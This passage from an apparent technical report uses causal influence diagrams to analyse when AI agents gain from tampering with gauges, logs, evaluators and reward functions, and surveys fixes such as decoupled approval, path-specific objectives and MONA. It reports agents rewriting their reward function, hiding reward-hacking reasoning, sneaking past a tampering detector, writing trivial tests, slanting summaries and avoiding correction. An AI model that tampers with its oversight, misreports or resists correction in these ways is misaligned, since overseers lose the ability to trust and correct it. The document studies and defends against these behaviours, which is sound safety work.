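| Rule for D2 | Utility with log off | Utility with log on | Control incentive on the log at D1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the shortcut | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Take it half the time | 0.75 | 0.25 | yes |
| Never take it | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

If the agent always takes the shortcut, its best choice at D1 is to switch the log off, which gives it 1 more unit of utility than leaving it on. If it never takes the shortcut, the log doesn't affect its utility. If it takes the shortcut with probability p, it gains exactly p by switching the log off, because its expected utility is 0.5 + 0.5p with the log off and 0.5 − 0.5p with it on. An agent that takes the shortcut one time in a hundred therefore has a small incentive, 0.01, to switch the log off.

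The only optimal policy is to switch the log off and take the shortcut, so the incentive exists under every optimal policy. Carey's "some optimal policy" and "some policy" versions therefore also hold. The "every policy" version fails because an agent that never takes the shortcut has no such incentive.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* restates Koller and Milch's definition of this kind of dependence, in which one decision strategically relies on another if changing only the rule for the other can make an optimal rule for the first suboptimal. Here each decision relies on the other. Leaving the log on is among the best choices if the agent never takes the shortcut, but a mistake if it always does. Taking the shortcut is best when the log is off and worst when it is on.

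An agent that improves one decision at a time could therefore stay honest for a while. Suppose it starts with the log on and takes no shortcut, which gives it a utility of 0.5. Taking the shortcut alone would cut its utility to 0, and switching off the log alone would change nothing. An analyst who assumed the agent's current behaviour at D2 would find no control incentive on the log. But the agent might switch the log off by chance, since this doesn't affect its utility. Taking the shortcut would then raise its utility to 1, and once the agent takes it, it has the full incentive to keep the log off. The path test would have marked the log from the start, because it allows for every rule at D2.

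Allowing for every rule can also make the warning too broad. Suppose the designers change the reward so that it no longer depends on the log. The shortcut now always gives a reward of 1, and the proper method always gives 0.5. Suppose also that the agent can now see the log before it chooses at D2. These changes remove the arrow L → U and add the arrow L → D2. Redrawing D2 as an ordinary node leaves the path D1 → L → D2 → U, so the test marks the log again.

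One optimal policy is to take the shortcut whether the log is on or off. Under this policy, the agent has no control incentive on the log. Another optimal policy is to switch the log off and take the shortcut only if the log is off. This policy also earns 1, but the agent would earn only 0.5 if the log were on, so it has a control incentive on the log.

Whatever functions are chosen for this graph, the agent has at least one optimal policy under which it lacks the incentive. The log affects the utility only through D2 and carries no information about which choice at D2 is best, so the agent can always do equally well by ignoring it. When a graph has several decisions, a path guarantees that some model has the incentive under at least one optimal policy, but not that any model has it under all of them. To tell whether this agent would interfere with its log, an engineer needs to know which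 optimal policy it follows.

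## Which part of the measurement to test

The path test marks every useful reading, even if the agent can never reach the gauge. The designer ties the reward to the gauge, which puts the reading M on a path to U, and expects the agent's proper work to show up on the gauge, which gives the path D → S → M. Together these make a path from the decision through the reading to the utility. That is why the tank's operator had a control incentive on the reading even in setting 2, where it would gain nothing from a jammed gauge.

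An engineer therefore learns nothing about tampering from a "yes" for the reading. A "no" would be surprising, because it would mean that either the reward doesn't depend on the gauge or the agent's work never affects it.

Diagrams with coarse nodes have the same problem. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) draws a diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize total reward over many steps. Each step has one node for the state of the world and one for the reward. The paper concludes that the agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from its current step to the last, though strictly the graph shows only that these incentives are possible. The conclusion would be the same for an agent with no access to any sensor, because the state node includes both the work and the instruments.

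### Five parts of one measurement

The tank's first diagram has separate nodes for the true state S, the gauge's condition C and the reading M, and utility depends directly on the reading. Most real checks have more steps between the reading and the utility. Suppose the reading goes into a log, L, and an evaluator reads the log and returns a verdict, V, which is 1 for "safe". Utility is now V minus the cost of the decision. Another node, E, represents whatever determines how the evaluator turns a log into a verdict, such as a program's code, a person's beliefs, or a grading model's weights and prompt.

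The intended route is D → S → M → L → V → U. The agent may also have a direct arrow to C, L or E, and each lets it get the verdict without doing the work.

| Part | Fragment to look for | What a path through it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True state S | D → S → M → L → V → U | The agent can earn the verdict by doing its work |
| Instrument condition C | D → C → M → L → V → U | The agent can change how the reading depends on the true state |
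| Reading M | S → M ← C | Nothing on its own, since the agent's work already passes through M |
| Record L | D → L → V → U | The agent can write to the log without going through the instrument |
| Evaluator E | D → E → V → U | The agent can change the verdict that the same log receives |

An engineer should want the path through S, because without it the agent can't earn a good verdict by doing its job. The plain test always marks M and L because they lie on this path. C and E don't, so a mark on either one is worth investigating.

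To test the reading, the engineer can delete S → M, the arrow that carries the honest signal, and look for a remaining path from the decision to the reading. If there is none, no decision can change how the reading depends on the tank. In the tank diagram, D → C → M remains. To test the log, the engineer can delete M → L and look for a path from the decision to the log.

The test should remove only that one arrow. Suppose very high pressure can burst the gauge, which adds an arrow S → C. The operator could then disable the gauge by overfilling the tank. The search finds this route, D → S → C → M, if S → C stays in the graph.

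Researchers who look for faults rather than tampering split measurements for a similar reason. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) treats a broken mechanism and a broken sensor as different interventions. A broken mechanism changes the true value and everything downstream of it, while a broken sensor changes only the observed value, and the true value still affects the rest of the system. *RECLAIM* (2026) joins the true and measured variables in a single "measurement graph", which also includes outside factors that act on the measuring system. Neither paper's graph has a decision node, so neither can be used to show whether anyone gains from the fault.

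### Tampering with the input and tampering with the reward function

In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues draw separate diagrams for two of these parts. Their examples use a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its task is to gather only diamonds.

The first diagram has a variable Θ^O for the relation between the state of the world and the observation that the reward function receives. Tampering with the reward function's input follows the path A₁ → Θ₂^O → O₂ → R₂. The agent's first action changes the relation, which changes the next observation and so the next reward.

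In the example, the agent sees only four tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. When the agent steps on a special tile, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to its camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without having to move any real diamonds.

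The engineer must define the instrument condition with care. If a picture is taped to the lens, this camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the image no longer tracks the diamonds. This is why Everitt and colleagues define tampering in terms of the features that matter to the task, rather than the full state of the world. For the tank, C should cover anything that can come between the pressure and the display, such as a closed valve in the pipe that feeds the gauge.

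Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar case, in which an agent must push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to push a box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole. This increases its total reward as long as the detour takes fewer than 100 steps. The camera affects the reward only by ending the episode, so the path runs from the camera's line of sight, through what the camera sees, to whether the agent can still earn reward for the second box.

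The second diagram by Everitt and colleagues replaces Θ^O with Θ^R, the reward function that the system actually runs, which may differ from the one the user intended. The path is A₁ → Θ₂^R → R₂. In the example, the reward is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

At first the two numbers reward rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects them to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Each number also has a tile that flips it between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on it. One diamond and two rocks score 1 − 2 = −1 with the user's corrections, but 3 if both numbers are +1. An optimal agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues also count avoiding the user as tampering, because the designers rely on the correction.

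Everitt and colleagues' state, observation, Θ^O and Θ^R correspond to the true state, reading, instrument condition and evaluator. Their diagram has no separate node for the record. The reward function may use the whole history of observations and actions, but the agent cannot edit that history in the diagram. In practice, an agent with write access to the disk that stores a log can edit the log. A forged entry is a false input if the evaluator judges the agent from the log, but it changes the reward function if developers use the log to train the evaluator, as they do when human ratings train a reward model. Everitt and colleagues call tampering with this training data feedback tampering and treat it as a form of reward function tampering.

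Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function is a program that takes a string of bits, so anyone with a copy can run it on any input. The relation between the world and that input can't be tested this way, because it starts from a state of the world, which nobody can supply on demand. Engineers can therefore check the evaluator by replaying saved logs, but to check the gauge, they need a second look at the tank.

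Language models have occasionally tampered with a reward function in experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to do so. This happened less than 1% of the time, but neither retraining nor harmlessness training eliminated it. The review rates the evidence on reward hacking as weakly positive, partly because such training may not arise naturally.

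### Records that the agent writes

The software agent in the earlier example could switch off its log, but an agent can also gain from a log that stays on and contains no false entries. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that satisfy procedural requirements, such as making a tool call, without really using the tool's output. The log accurately records the call, but not whether the answer rests on the output, which is the fact that matters. In the graph, the arrow from the true state to the reading is missing, so the measurement is flawed even if no one tampers with the log.

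Some records are made without an instrument. A chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it acts, and overseers may read it as a record of the model's plans. The agent writes this text, so nobody can remove the arrow D → L. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites work by Baker and colleagues, who found that penalising models for reasoning about reward hacking can lead them to hide the behaviour. The path test gives one possible explanation. If developers only read the record, and nothing they do with it affects the reward, no path leads from L to U. The penalty adds that path, and with it a possible incentive to control the text.

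### Models that grade other models

For a coding agent, the true state might be whether the program does what the user asked. The instrument is the test harness, the reading is the test results, the record is the session transcript, and the evaluator is a second language model and its prompt. Much of this passes through the agent's scaffold, the code that handles the model's inputs and outputs and connects it to tools. An agent that can edit its scaffold may therefore have arrows into both the record and the evaluator.

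The record and the evaluator are separate nodes because something can influence the evaluator without changing the record. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that gather their own evidence about whether an agent succeeded. The experimenters added one sentence hinting at a verdict and left the transcript unchanged, so any effect of the hint had to come through the evaluator's condition. Even a weak hint, from someone who claimed only to have skimmed the work, flipped about one in ten of the judge's correct verdicts. The experimenters wrote the hints, so the result doesn't show that agents write such hints, but it gives an engineer reason to draw D → E wherever the agent's own text can reach the judge's prompt.

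A judge that gathers its own evidence has more arrows into its verdict in the diagram, one for each source it uses. The definition in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers judges that retrieve documents, probe the workspace or reuse stored evaluation results. The agent under review may have written the files in that workspace. Gathering evidence makes the judge less dependent on the transcript, but it gives the agent other ways to influence the verdict.

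Sometimes the agent's assigned job includes writing part of the evaluator. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward if the code passed those tests. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, which may have affected what it learned.

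*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends never treating a model's verdict as final. In its design for self-improving agents, fixed mechanical checks can reject a change that the judge has approved. This limits which changes get through when the judge is fooled, but the agent still needs the judge's approval, so the path through E remains.

Few recent works draw such diagrams for language models, and those that come close leave out parts of the split. The diagram in *MONA* has a node for the grader's approval but none for the grader. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) has separate variables for a model's trajectory, the verifier's label, what a monitor observes and what it decides. But it has no decision or utility nodes, and it fixes the observation and monitoring rules, so the model under test can't change them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites influence diagrams as a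 way to describe existing incentives, but aims to install new incentives in an agent's runtime.

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) comes closest to a diagram of an agent at work. A language model agent draws an influence diagram of its own task, uses it to choose actions and revises it as it learns more. This may help a cooperative agent notice risks. The diagram is weaker evidence for an engineer who doubts the agent, because the agent decides which arrows to draw.

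### A sensor that the agent reads itself

Agents also use sensors to guide their own decisions. Suppose the tank's operator acts twice. At D1 it either leaves the gauge alone or jams it, which lowers its utility by 0.1. It then reads the gauge, and at D2 it either waits or vents the tank, which lowers its utility by 0.4. Before the reading, the coin determines whether the tank is safe, and venting always makes it safe. If we redraw D2 as an ordinary node, the path D1 → C → M → D2 → U identifies the gauge as a possible target for tampering.

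What the operator gains from the gauge depends on what its reward follows at the end.

| The final reward follows | Leave the gauge alone | Jam the gauge | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the true state, checked by an inspector | 0.8 | 0.5 | leave it alone |
| a last reading of the same gauge | 0.8 | 0.9 | jam it |

With a working gauge, the operator waits when it reads "safe" and earns 1, and vents when it reads "unsafe" and earns 0.6, for an average of 0.8. If an inspector checks the tank, an operator that jams the gauge loses this information, and its best option is to vent every time for 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5. The operator has a control incentive on the gauge, but it gains by keeping the gauge accurate, because a jam would mislead it into always waiting and cut its average from 0.8 to 0.5.

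If the reward depends on a final reading of the gauge, the operator can jam the gauge, wait, and earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Secretly repairing the gauge would cut this to at most 0.7. The path test flags the gauge in both cases.

Everitt and colleagues offer another rule that separates some of these cases. If every path from a variable to the utility passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent can gain from influencing the variable only by making it more informative about something else. The inspector's tank meets this condition, but the other tank doesn't, because the gauge also reaches the utility through the last reading. Once the path test marks an instrument, an engineer can remove the agent's later decisions from the graph and check whether the instrument still has a path to the utility. If it does, the engineer can't tell from the graph which way the agent would push.

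Everitt and colleagues also expect some protection when the agent and the reward function share a sensor, because an agent that corrupts the sensor loses information it may need. Separate sensors remove this deterrent. Even with a shared sensor, the deterrent can be weak, as in the second tank, where the operator no longer needs to know the pressure once the gauge is jammed.

A more informative record is not always better. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

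Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to slant its summaries. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality.

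The summary is a record that the agent reads later (D1 → L → D2 → U), and the agent gained by making it more informative than the designers allowed. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the signal. They suspect the model already tended to avoid such mentions before training. The monitor's path to the utility therefore seems to explain little of the behaviour, and the agent's own use of the summary seems to explain more.

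### An evaluator whose beliefs the agent can change

A human rater's condition includes the rater's beliefs, and the rater must learn about a piece of work to judge it. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, draws the path from the agent's behaviour through the human to the feedback. Its example is a summary that sounds credible but leaves out key points. The path exists even if the agent and the rater interact only once. David Lindner, one of the *MONA* researchers, accepts a similar limit in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025), saying that an agent can still gain within a single step by winning approval through bad means.

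Honest reporting uses the same arrow, D → E. Suppose a supervisor judges the tank only from the operator's report, and the operator doesn't see the gauge before acting. If the operator vents the tank and reports "safe", the report is true and the operator earns 0.6. If it waits and reports "safe", it earns 1, though the report is true only half the time. Both reports change the supervisor's belief to the same value through that arrow.

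The difference appears only in how the belief depends on the tank. Suppose the supervisor inspects the tank after a fraction q of "safe" reports and gives a verdict of 0 if the tank is unsafe. Waiting and claiming "safe" now earns 1 − 0.5q on average, so venting earns more only if q exceeds 0.8. The diagram has an arrow from report to belief for every value of q, so the engineer has to know how often the supervisor checks to tell whether the operator gains from a false report.

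An essay on the forum LessWrong, *An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to*, argues that nobody can remove this arrow completely and still get useful feedback. In the reward tampering diagrams, the user's intended reward function never changes. The essay extends them so that an agent's arguments can change what the user wants, which changes the reward function the system runs. It calls unintended changes of this kind belief tampering. Its example is an AI that runs a company for shareholders who care only about profit. If the AI gains by keeping that goal, it may also gain by giving the shareholders false emissions data, so that they never ask it to cut pollution.

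Adding advisers doesn't remove the path from the agent's behaviour through the human to the feedback. Ward and colleagues add a helper agent that points out errors in the work before the human rates it, which puts the helper on a path to the feedback too. If the human instead gets advice from a tool that interprets the model's internal workings, and the analyst treats those workings as a decision, the model may gain by distorting the tool's interpretation. The helper may still make deception harder, but the graph can't show that.

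An engineer could split the rater further, into beliefs about the case at hand and standards for judging any case. A path through the beliefs is unavoidable, but a path through the standards is more suspicious, as when a recommender system makes users more emotional to win more "likes". According to the LessWrong essay, such splits probably won't often work, because beliefs depend too closely on one another.

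A harmless goal doesn't remove the path either. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. Whatever its goal, such an agent benefits from a lower chance that people will override it, and it can lower that chance by influencing its overseers without harming anyone. Clark limits the argument to cases where the benefit of some such action outweighs what the agent gives up to take it. An agent that is unsure of its goal may prefer to defer to its overseers.

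The agent may also be wrong about the evaluator. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) extends influence diagrams to several agents who hold different beliefs about the situation and about one another. In its example, a human tests whether an AI agent is truthful, but the agent believes the test is for dangerous capabilities. The human's diagram and the agent's can then have different arrows, so the path test may mark a variable in one but not the other.

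## Objectives that remove the incentive

When the path test marks an instrument, an engineer can change the environment, for example by sealing the gauge so that no arrow runs from the operator's decision to the gauge's condition. This isn't always possible, since a coding agent needs write access to do its job and a human rater has to hear from a system to judge it. Designers can instead change what counts towards the agent's score, so that the operator could still jam the gauge but would gain nothing from it.

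The path test still works when applied to the diagram of the objective the agent optimises, because an optimal agent's incentives come from that diagram. That diagram may have fewer arrows than the diagram of the world, where the path D → C → M → U remains. For each design, the engineer needs to know which arrow it removes, which nodes then lose their control incentive, and what the designer has to know or trust to compute the new objective.

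### Judging the future by today's reward function

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t^R) over future steps, where S_t is the state at step t and Θ_t^R is the reward function running at that step. If the agent can edit the program that computes its reward, it can gain by doing so, because the edit changes Θ^R at later steps.

In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues analyse a fix that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At step k, the agent scores every future state with its current reward function, Θ_k^R, so it maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k^R). This removes the arrow from each later reward function to the reward at that step. The agent's actions at step k can't change Θ_k^R, because that function was already in place.

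A problem arises if someone changes the agent's reward function, because the agent will then use the new one. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that plan for such a change from agents that don't.

An agent that plans for changes to its reward function still has the path A₁ → Θ₂^R → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. It scores highest on its current function if its later actions also optimize that function, so it may have an incentive to keep the function unchanged. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the initial function mistakenly rewards rocks, the optimal agent of this kind gathers rocks and avoids the user who would correct the function.

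An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function chooses each action as if its current function would determine all its future actions. No path then leads from Θ₂^R to any reward it optimizes, so it has no control incentive on the reward function. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds once the user has corrected the function.

Both results hold only if the designer can justify leaving certain arrows out of the diagram. The reward function has to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people could see it, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The reward for a given state also must not depend on which reward function is running at the time. For the agent that plans ahead, the function must also carry no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent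 might edit the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

Which kind of agent is better depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental damage to the reward function or about losing the ability to correct it. Designers may also get one kind without choosing it, because of the learning algorithm they use. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, produce agents that plan for later changes, while Q-learning, which learns from the best action available next, produces agents that ignore them.

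The evidence is the worked grid and a set of arguments about diagrams. Everitt and colleagues trained no agents and named practical algorithms as the next step. The design also leaves an incentive to tamper with the gauge. An operator that judges the future by today's evaluator has no reason to edit the evaluator, but jamming the gauge still earns 0.9, because the jam changes the readings today's evaluator will receive.

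### Rewards computed from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues address gauge tampering with Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to compute the reward from the agent's belief state. The belief state, which an agent keeps when it plans with a model of the world, is a summary of its past observations and actions that is sufficient for predicting what comes next. Hibbard's change removes the direct arrow from the observation to the reward. Observations then affect the reward only through the belief state, which also accounts for what the agent has done to its own instruments.

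Suppose the utility in the tank example is the probability that the operator assigns to the tank being safe, minus the cost of the AI's action. The operator reads the gauge before the designer computes the reward.

- If it waits, an honest gauge takes its belief to 1 or 0, each half the time, and it earns 0.5 on average.
- If it vents, it is certain that the tank is safe and earns 0.6.
- If it jams the gauge, the display shows "safe", but the operator knows why. Its belief stays at 0.5 and it earns 0.4.

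These are the values the designer would get by rewarding the true state directly, because the average of an accurate belief equals the true probability.

The designer now has to trust the belief. If the operator's model treats the gauge as accurate whatever happens to it, jamming the gauge would raise the belief to 1, and an agent that learned by trial and error would find the 0.9 again.

The reward function must also read the belief correctly, and a belief inside a neural network is a list of numbers with no labels. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If further training replaced one with the other, the same reward function would start to reward the opposite behaviour. As before, an agent that plans for such changes may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, while an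 agent that ignores them has none, provided that the model is private and the reward function is fixed.

Finally, the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done. Training a model to predict observations doesn't push it to represent a fact that never shows up in any of them, like the sunshine that the weather station doesn't measure. The method works in the grid with fake diamonds because the agent's camera starts clean and the agent can clear it again, so its predictions continue to depend on where the real diamonds are. Everitt and colleagues leave it to experiment to determine whether anyone can train a large network to have beliefs that a reward function can read.

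### Approval for actions the agent did not take

A few months before the March 2021 version of that paper, several of the same researchers tested a different idea on trained neural networks. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at every step. It executes one and asks a supervisor about the other, called the query. It learns only from the supervisor's answer, an approval score that already takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent maximises it one step at a time.

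If the executed action tampers with the feedback, it distorts the answer to a query about a different, independently chosen action. A diagram that treats the query as the decision has no path from the query to the feedback channel, so the channel no longer has a control incentive.

In the tank example, suppose the supervisor's honest scores are 0.5 for waiting, 0.6 for venting and 0.4 for jamming, and that jamming adds 0.5 to the next score the agent receives. If the agent learns from scores for the action it just took, jamming appears to be worth 0.9, more than either alternative. If it instead learns from independent queries and jams with probability p, the extra 0.5 is added a fraction p of the time, whichever action it asks about. The average scores are then 0.5 + 0.5p for waiting, 0.6 + 0.5p for venting and 0.4 + 0.5p for jamming, so venting scores highest for every p.

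Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy gradients, a family of methods that adjusts the policy in proportion to score × ∇ log π(k | s), where k is the query. Let δ be the honest score and c the distortion. Because k is independent of the executed action, the average adjustment splits into

E[δ ∇ log π] + E[c] · E[∇ log π].

The last factor is always zero because the action probabilities sum to 1 however the policy changes, so the distortion drops out.

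The proof requires the distortion to shift every score by the same amount. If jamming raised only the score for jamming, by 0.5, the average score for jamming would be 0.4 + 0.5p, where p is the fraction of the time the agent jams. Jamming would then score higher than venting once p exceeded 0.4. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering violate this assumption.

The experiments used a simulated 3D world that stores the agent's feedback, a score, as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The agent's task is to collect apples. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent saw ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

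| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average task return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the executed action, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the executed action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
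| Trained on true rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Since even the last agent disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, some of the recorded tampering was probably accidental. The figures are averages over two training runs. The researchers used a network trained on the true rewards as the "supervisor", so they did not test how well a person could play that role.

Penalising tampering can teach an agent to evade detection. The detector, a separate network, ended the episode when it judged tampering likely. It had caught 98% of episodes by an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before, but the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

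The agents that received approval for their executed actions also tampered much less than ordinary agents. They threw the blocks when they came across them on the way to the apples, but never went out of their way to create an opportunity to tamper. Maximising approval one step at a time produces this effect even without decoupling.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise several of these designs in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They start from parts of the world they call "delicate", which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are one example. The condition of a gauge also fits, because any reward the designer writes for it has to rely on the gauge's own readings.

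The designer chooses a default action and calculates the utility as if the delicate variable had the value it would have under that default, while everything else follows from the agent's actual action. This objective uses the nested counterfactual from the definition of a control incentive. It removes every arrow that carries the agent's influence into the delicate variable, whether directly or through other parts of the world. Arrows out of the variable remain, so the agent can still respond to it.

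In the tank example, suppose the gauge's condition C is delicate and waiting is the default action. The utility then uses the reading that an untouched gauge would give. The expected utility is still 0.5 for waiting and 0.6 for venting. Jamming carries a penalty of 0.1 and leaves the tank's state to the coin flip, which an untouched gauge would report accurately, so the expected utility of jamming is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the operator vents.

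The result depends on two choices, which variable to treat as delicate and which action to use as the default.

| What the objective holds fixed | wait | vent | jam | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | jam |
| The gauge, as under "wait" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | vent |
| The gauge, as under "jam" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | wait |
| The reading, as under "wait" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | wait |

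In the last three rows the operator has no control incentive on the gauge, but the operator does its job in only one of them. When the default is a jammed gauge, every action gets a "safe" reading, so the operator may as well do nothing. Holding the reading fixed removes both the tampering route and the arrow S → M, so the operator no longer gains by venting.

An example by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt shows how an agent can keep responding to a person's position without having an incentive to change it. The agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as delicate and fixed at "on the path", the agent takes the long way, but it still takes the short way if the person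 ends up in the river for some other reason. To check this, the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. Its average reward was 1.43, because it took the short way when the path was clear.

Their larger experiment uses a simulated recommender system from earlier work by David Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A population of small neural networks picks an article for each user and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and by assumption every user becomes slightly more interested in whatever the system shows. The simulation runs for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps copies of the best networks replace the worst. This selection favours networks that have made their users' tastes more predictable.

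Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated users' preferences as delicate, meaning the system should have no incentive to change them, but allowed it to influence users' loyalty. They applied the new objective to the score used to select which networks to keep. One version of the score used the users' initial preferences, another used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and a third used a simple rule for how tastes drift on their own. Over 100 random seeds, all three changed preferences less than the ordinary score did, and the version based on random recommendations did marginally better than the others. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty changed as before, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to training time.

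The objective removed the gain from changing users' preferences, but those preferences still drifted as a side effect of the recommendations. Even completely random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because users saw the same topics more often.

Several other designs are special cases of path-specific objectives. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe decoupled approval as a path-specific objective whose default is a second sample from the agent's own policy. Judging the future by today's reward function is another special case, in which the reward function is held at its present value.

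### The reading that nobody takes

To train on this objective, the designer has to know what the untouched gauge would have shown after the operator jammed the real one. In the tank example, the model supplies the answer. An untouched gauge shows the tank's true state, and the coin determines that state when the operator jams the gauge. With a real tank, jamming destroys the information the designer needs. A second gauge that the operator couldn't reach would provide it, but the designer could then simply base the reward on the second gauge.

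Averages over many runs can help, since the designer may be able to estimate how often tanks are safe after each action. But Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, citing a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, point out that experiments generally can't identify these effects once the agent acts over more than one time step. This is because the agent affects a variable that influences the utility both along a route the objective keeps and along one it cuts.

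The tank example has such a variable if an unsafe tank can burst the gauge, which adds the arrow S → C. The tank's state then affects the reading both directly, which the designer wants to keep, and through the gauge, which the designer wants to remove. To score venting, the objective needs the tank's state after venting and, for the gauge, the state the same tank would have had after waiting, but nobody can observe both states for one tank.

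In setting 3, venting makes the tank safe 90% of the time and waiting makes it safe 50% of the time. Suppose that a burst gauge always shows "unsafe". The untouched gauge survives only if the tank would have been safe without venting. If the same noise decides both outcomes, every tank that is safe after waiting is also safe after venting, so the average reading to use for venting is 0.5. If separate noise decides them, the average is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Both models predict the same results for every experiment in which an engineer vents some tanks and leaves others alone, so the engineer can't tell from such experiments which number belongs in the objective. In a simulator, however, the designer can find the answer in the code.

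The designer can avoid the problem with a cruder default, the gauge's condition at the start, before anything could burst it. The objective then needs only the state after venting, which is observable in principle. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt recommend this when the delicate variable changes little by itself. They stress that such approximations still remove the control incentive, as long as the value the designer fills in does not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. A bad approximation can make the agent worse at its task or give it odd priorities, but it doesn't bring back the gain from tampering.

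The designer also needs a correct graph and has to decide which variables count as delicate. For something like a person's preferences, that is an ethical choice.

### One step at a time, with an overseer's approval

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") avoids these counterfactuals by discarding later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it for agents whose plans may become too complicated for people to check.

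An ordinary agent at step i chooses the action a_i that maximises the expected sum of the rewards from step i to the last step T. A MONA agent maximises only

r_i^I + r_i^A,

where r_i^I is the immediate reward and r_i^A is an approval score. The overseer gives this score for how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

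In the diagram for action a_i, the later rewards are no longer utility nodes. The world's arrows from this step to the next all remain, but no arrow or path leads from the later states to anything that a_i earns credit for. Farquhar and colleagues state the consequence as Theorem 3.1:

- When it takes action a_i, a MONA agent has a control incentive on the current state s_i and the current rewards r_i^I and r_i^A.
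- It has no control incentive on the later states s_{i+1}, …, s_T or on the later rewards.
- An ordinary agent has a control incentive on all of these, from step i to the end.

The proof applies the path test to a diagram in which a_i influences s_i directly. For the ordinary agent, the path a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j reaches every later reward. For the MONA agent, the only paths from a_i to a utility node are a_i → s_i → r_i^I and a_i → s_i → r_i^A. Since a path shows only that an incentive is possible, the theorem's firm conclusion is that the MONA agent has no incentive to influence later variables.

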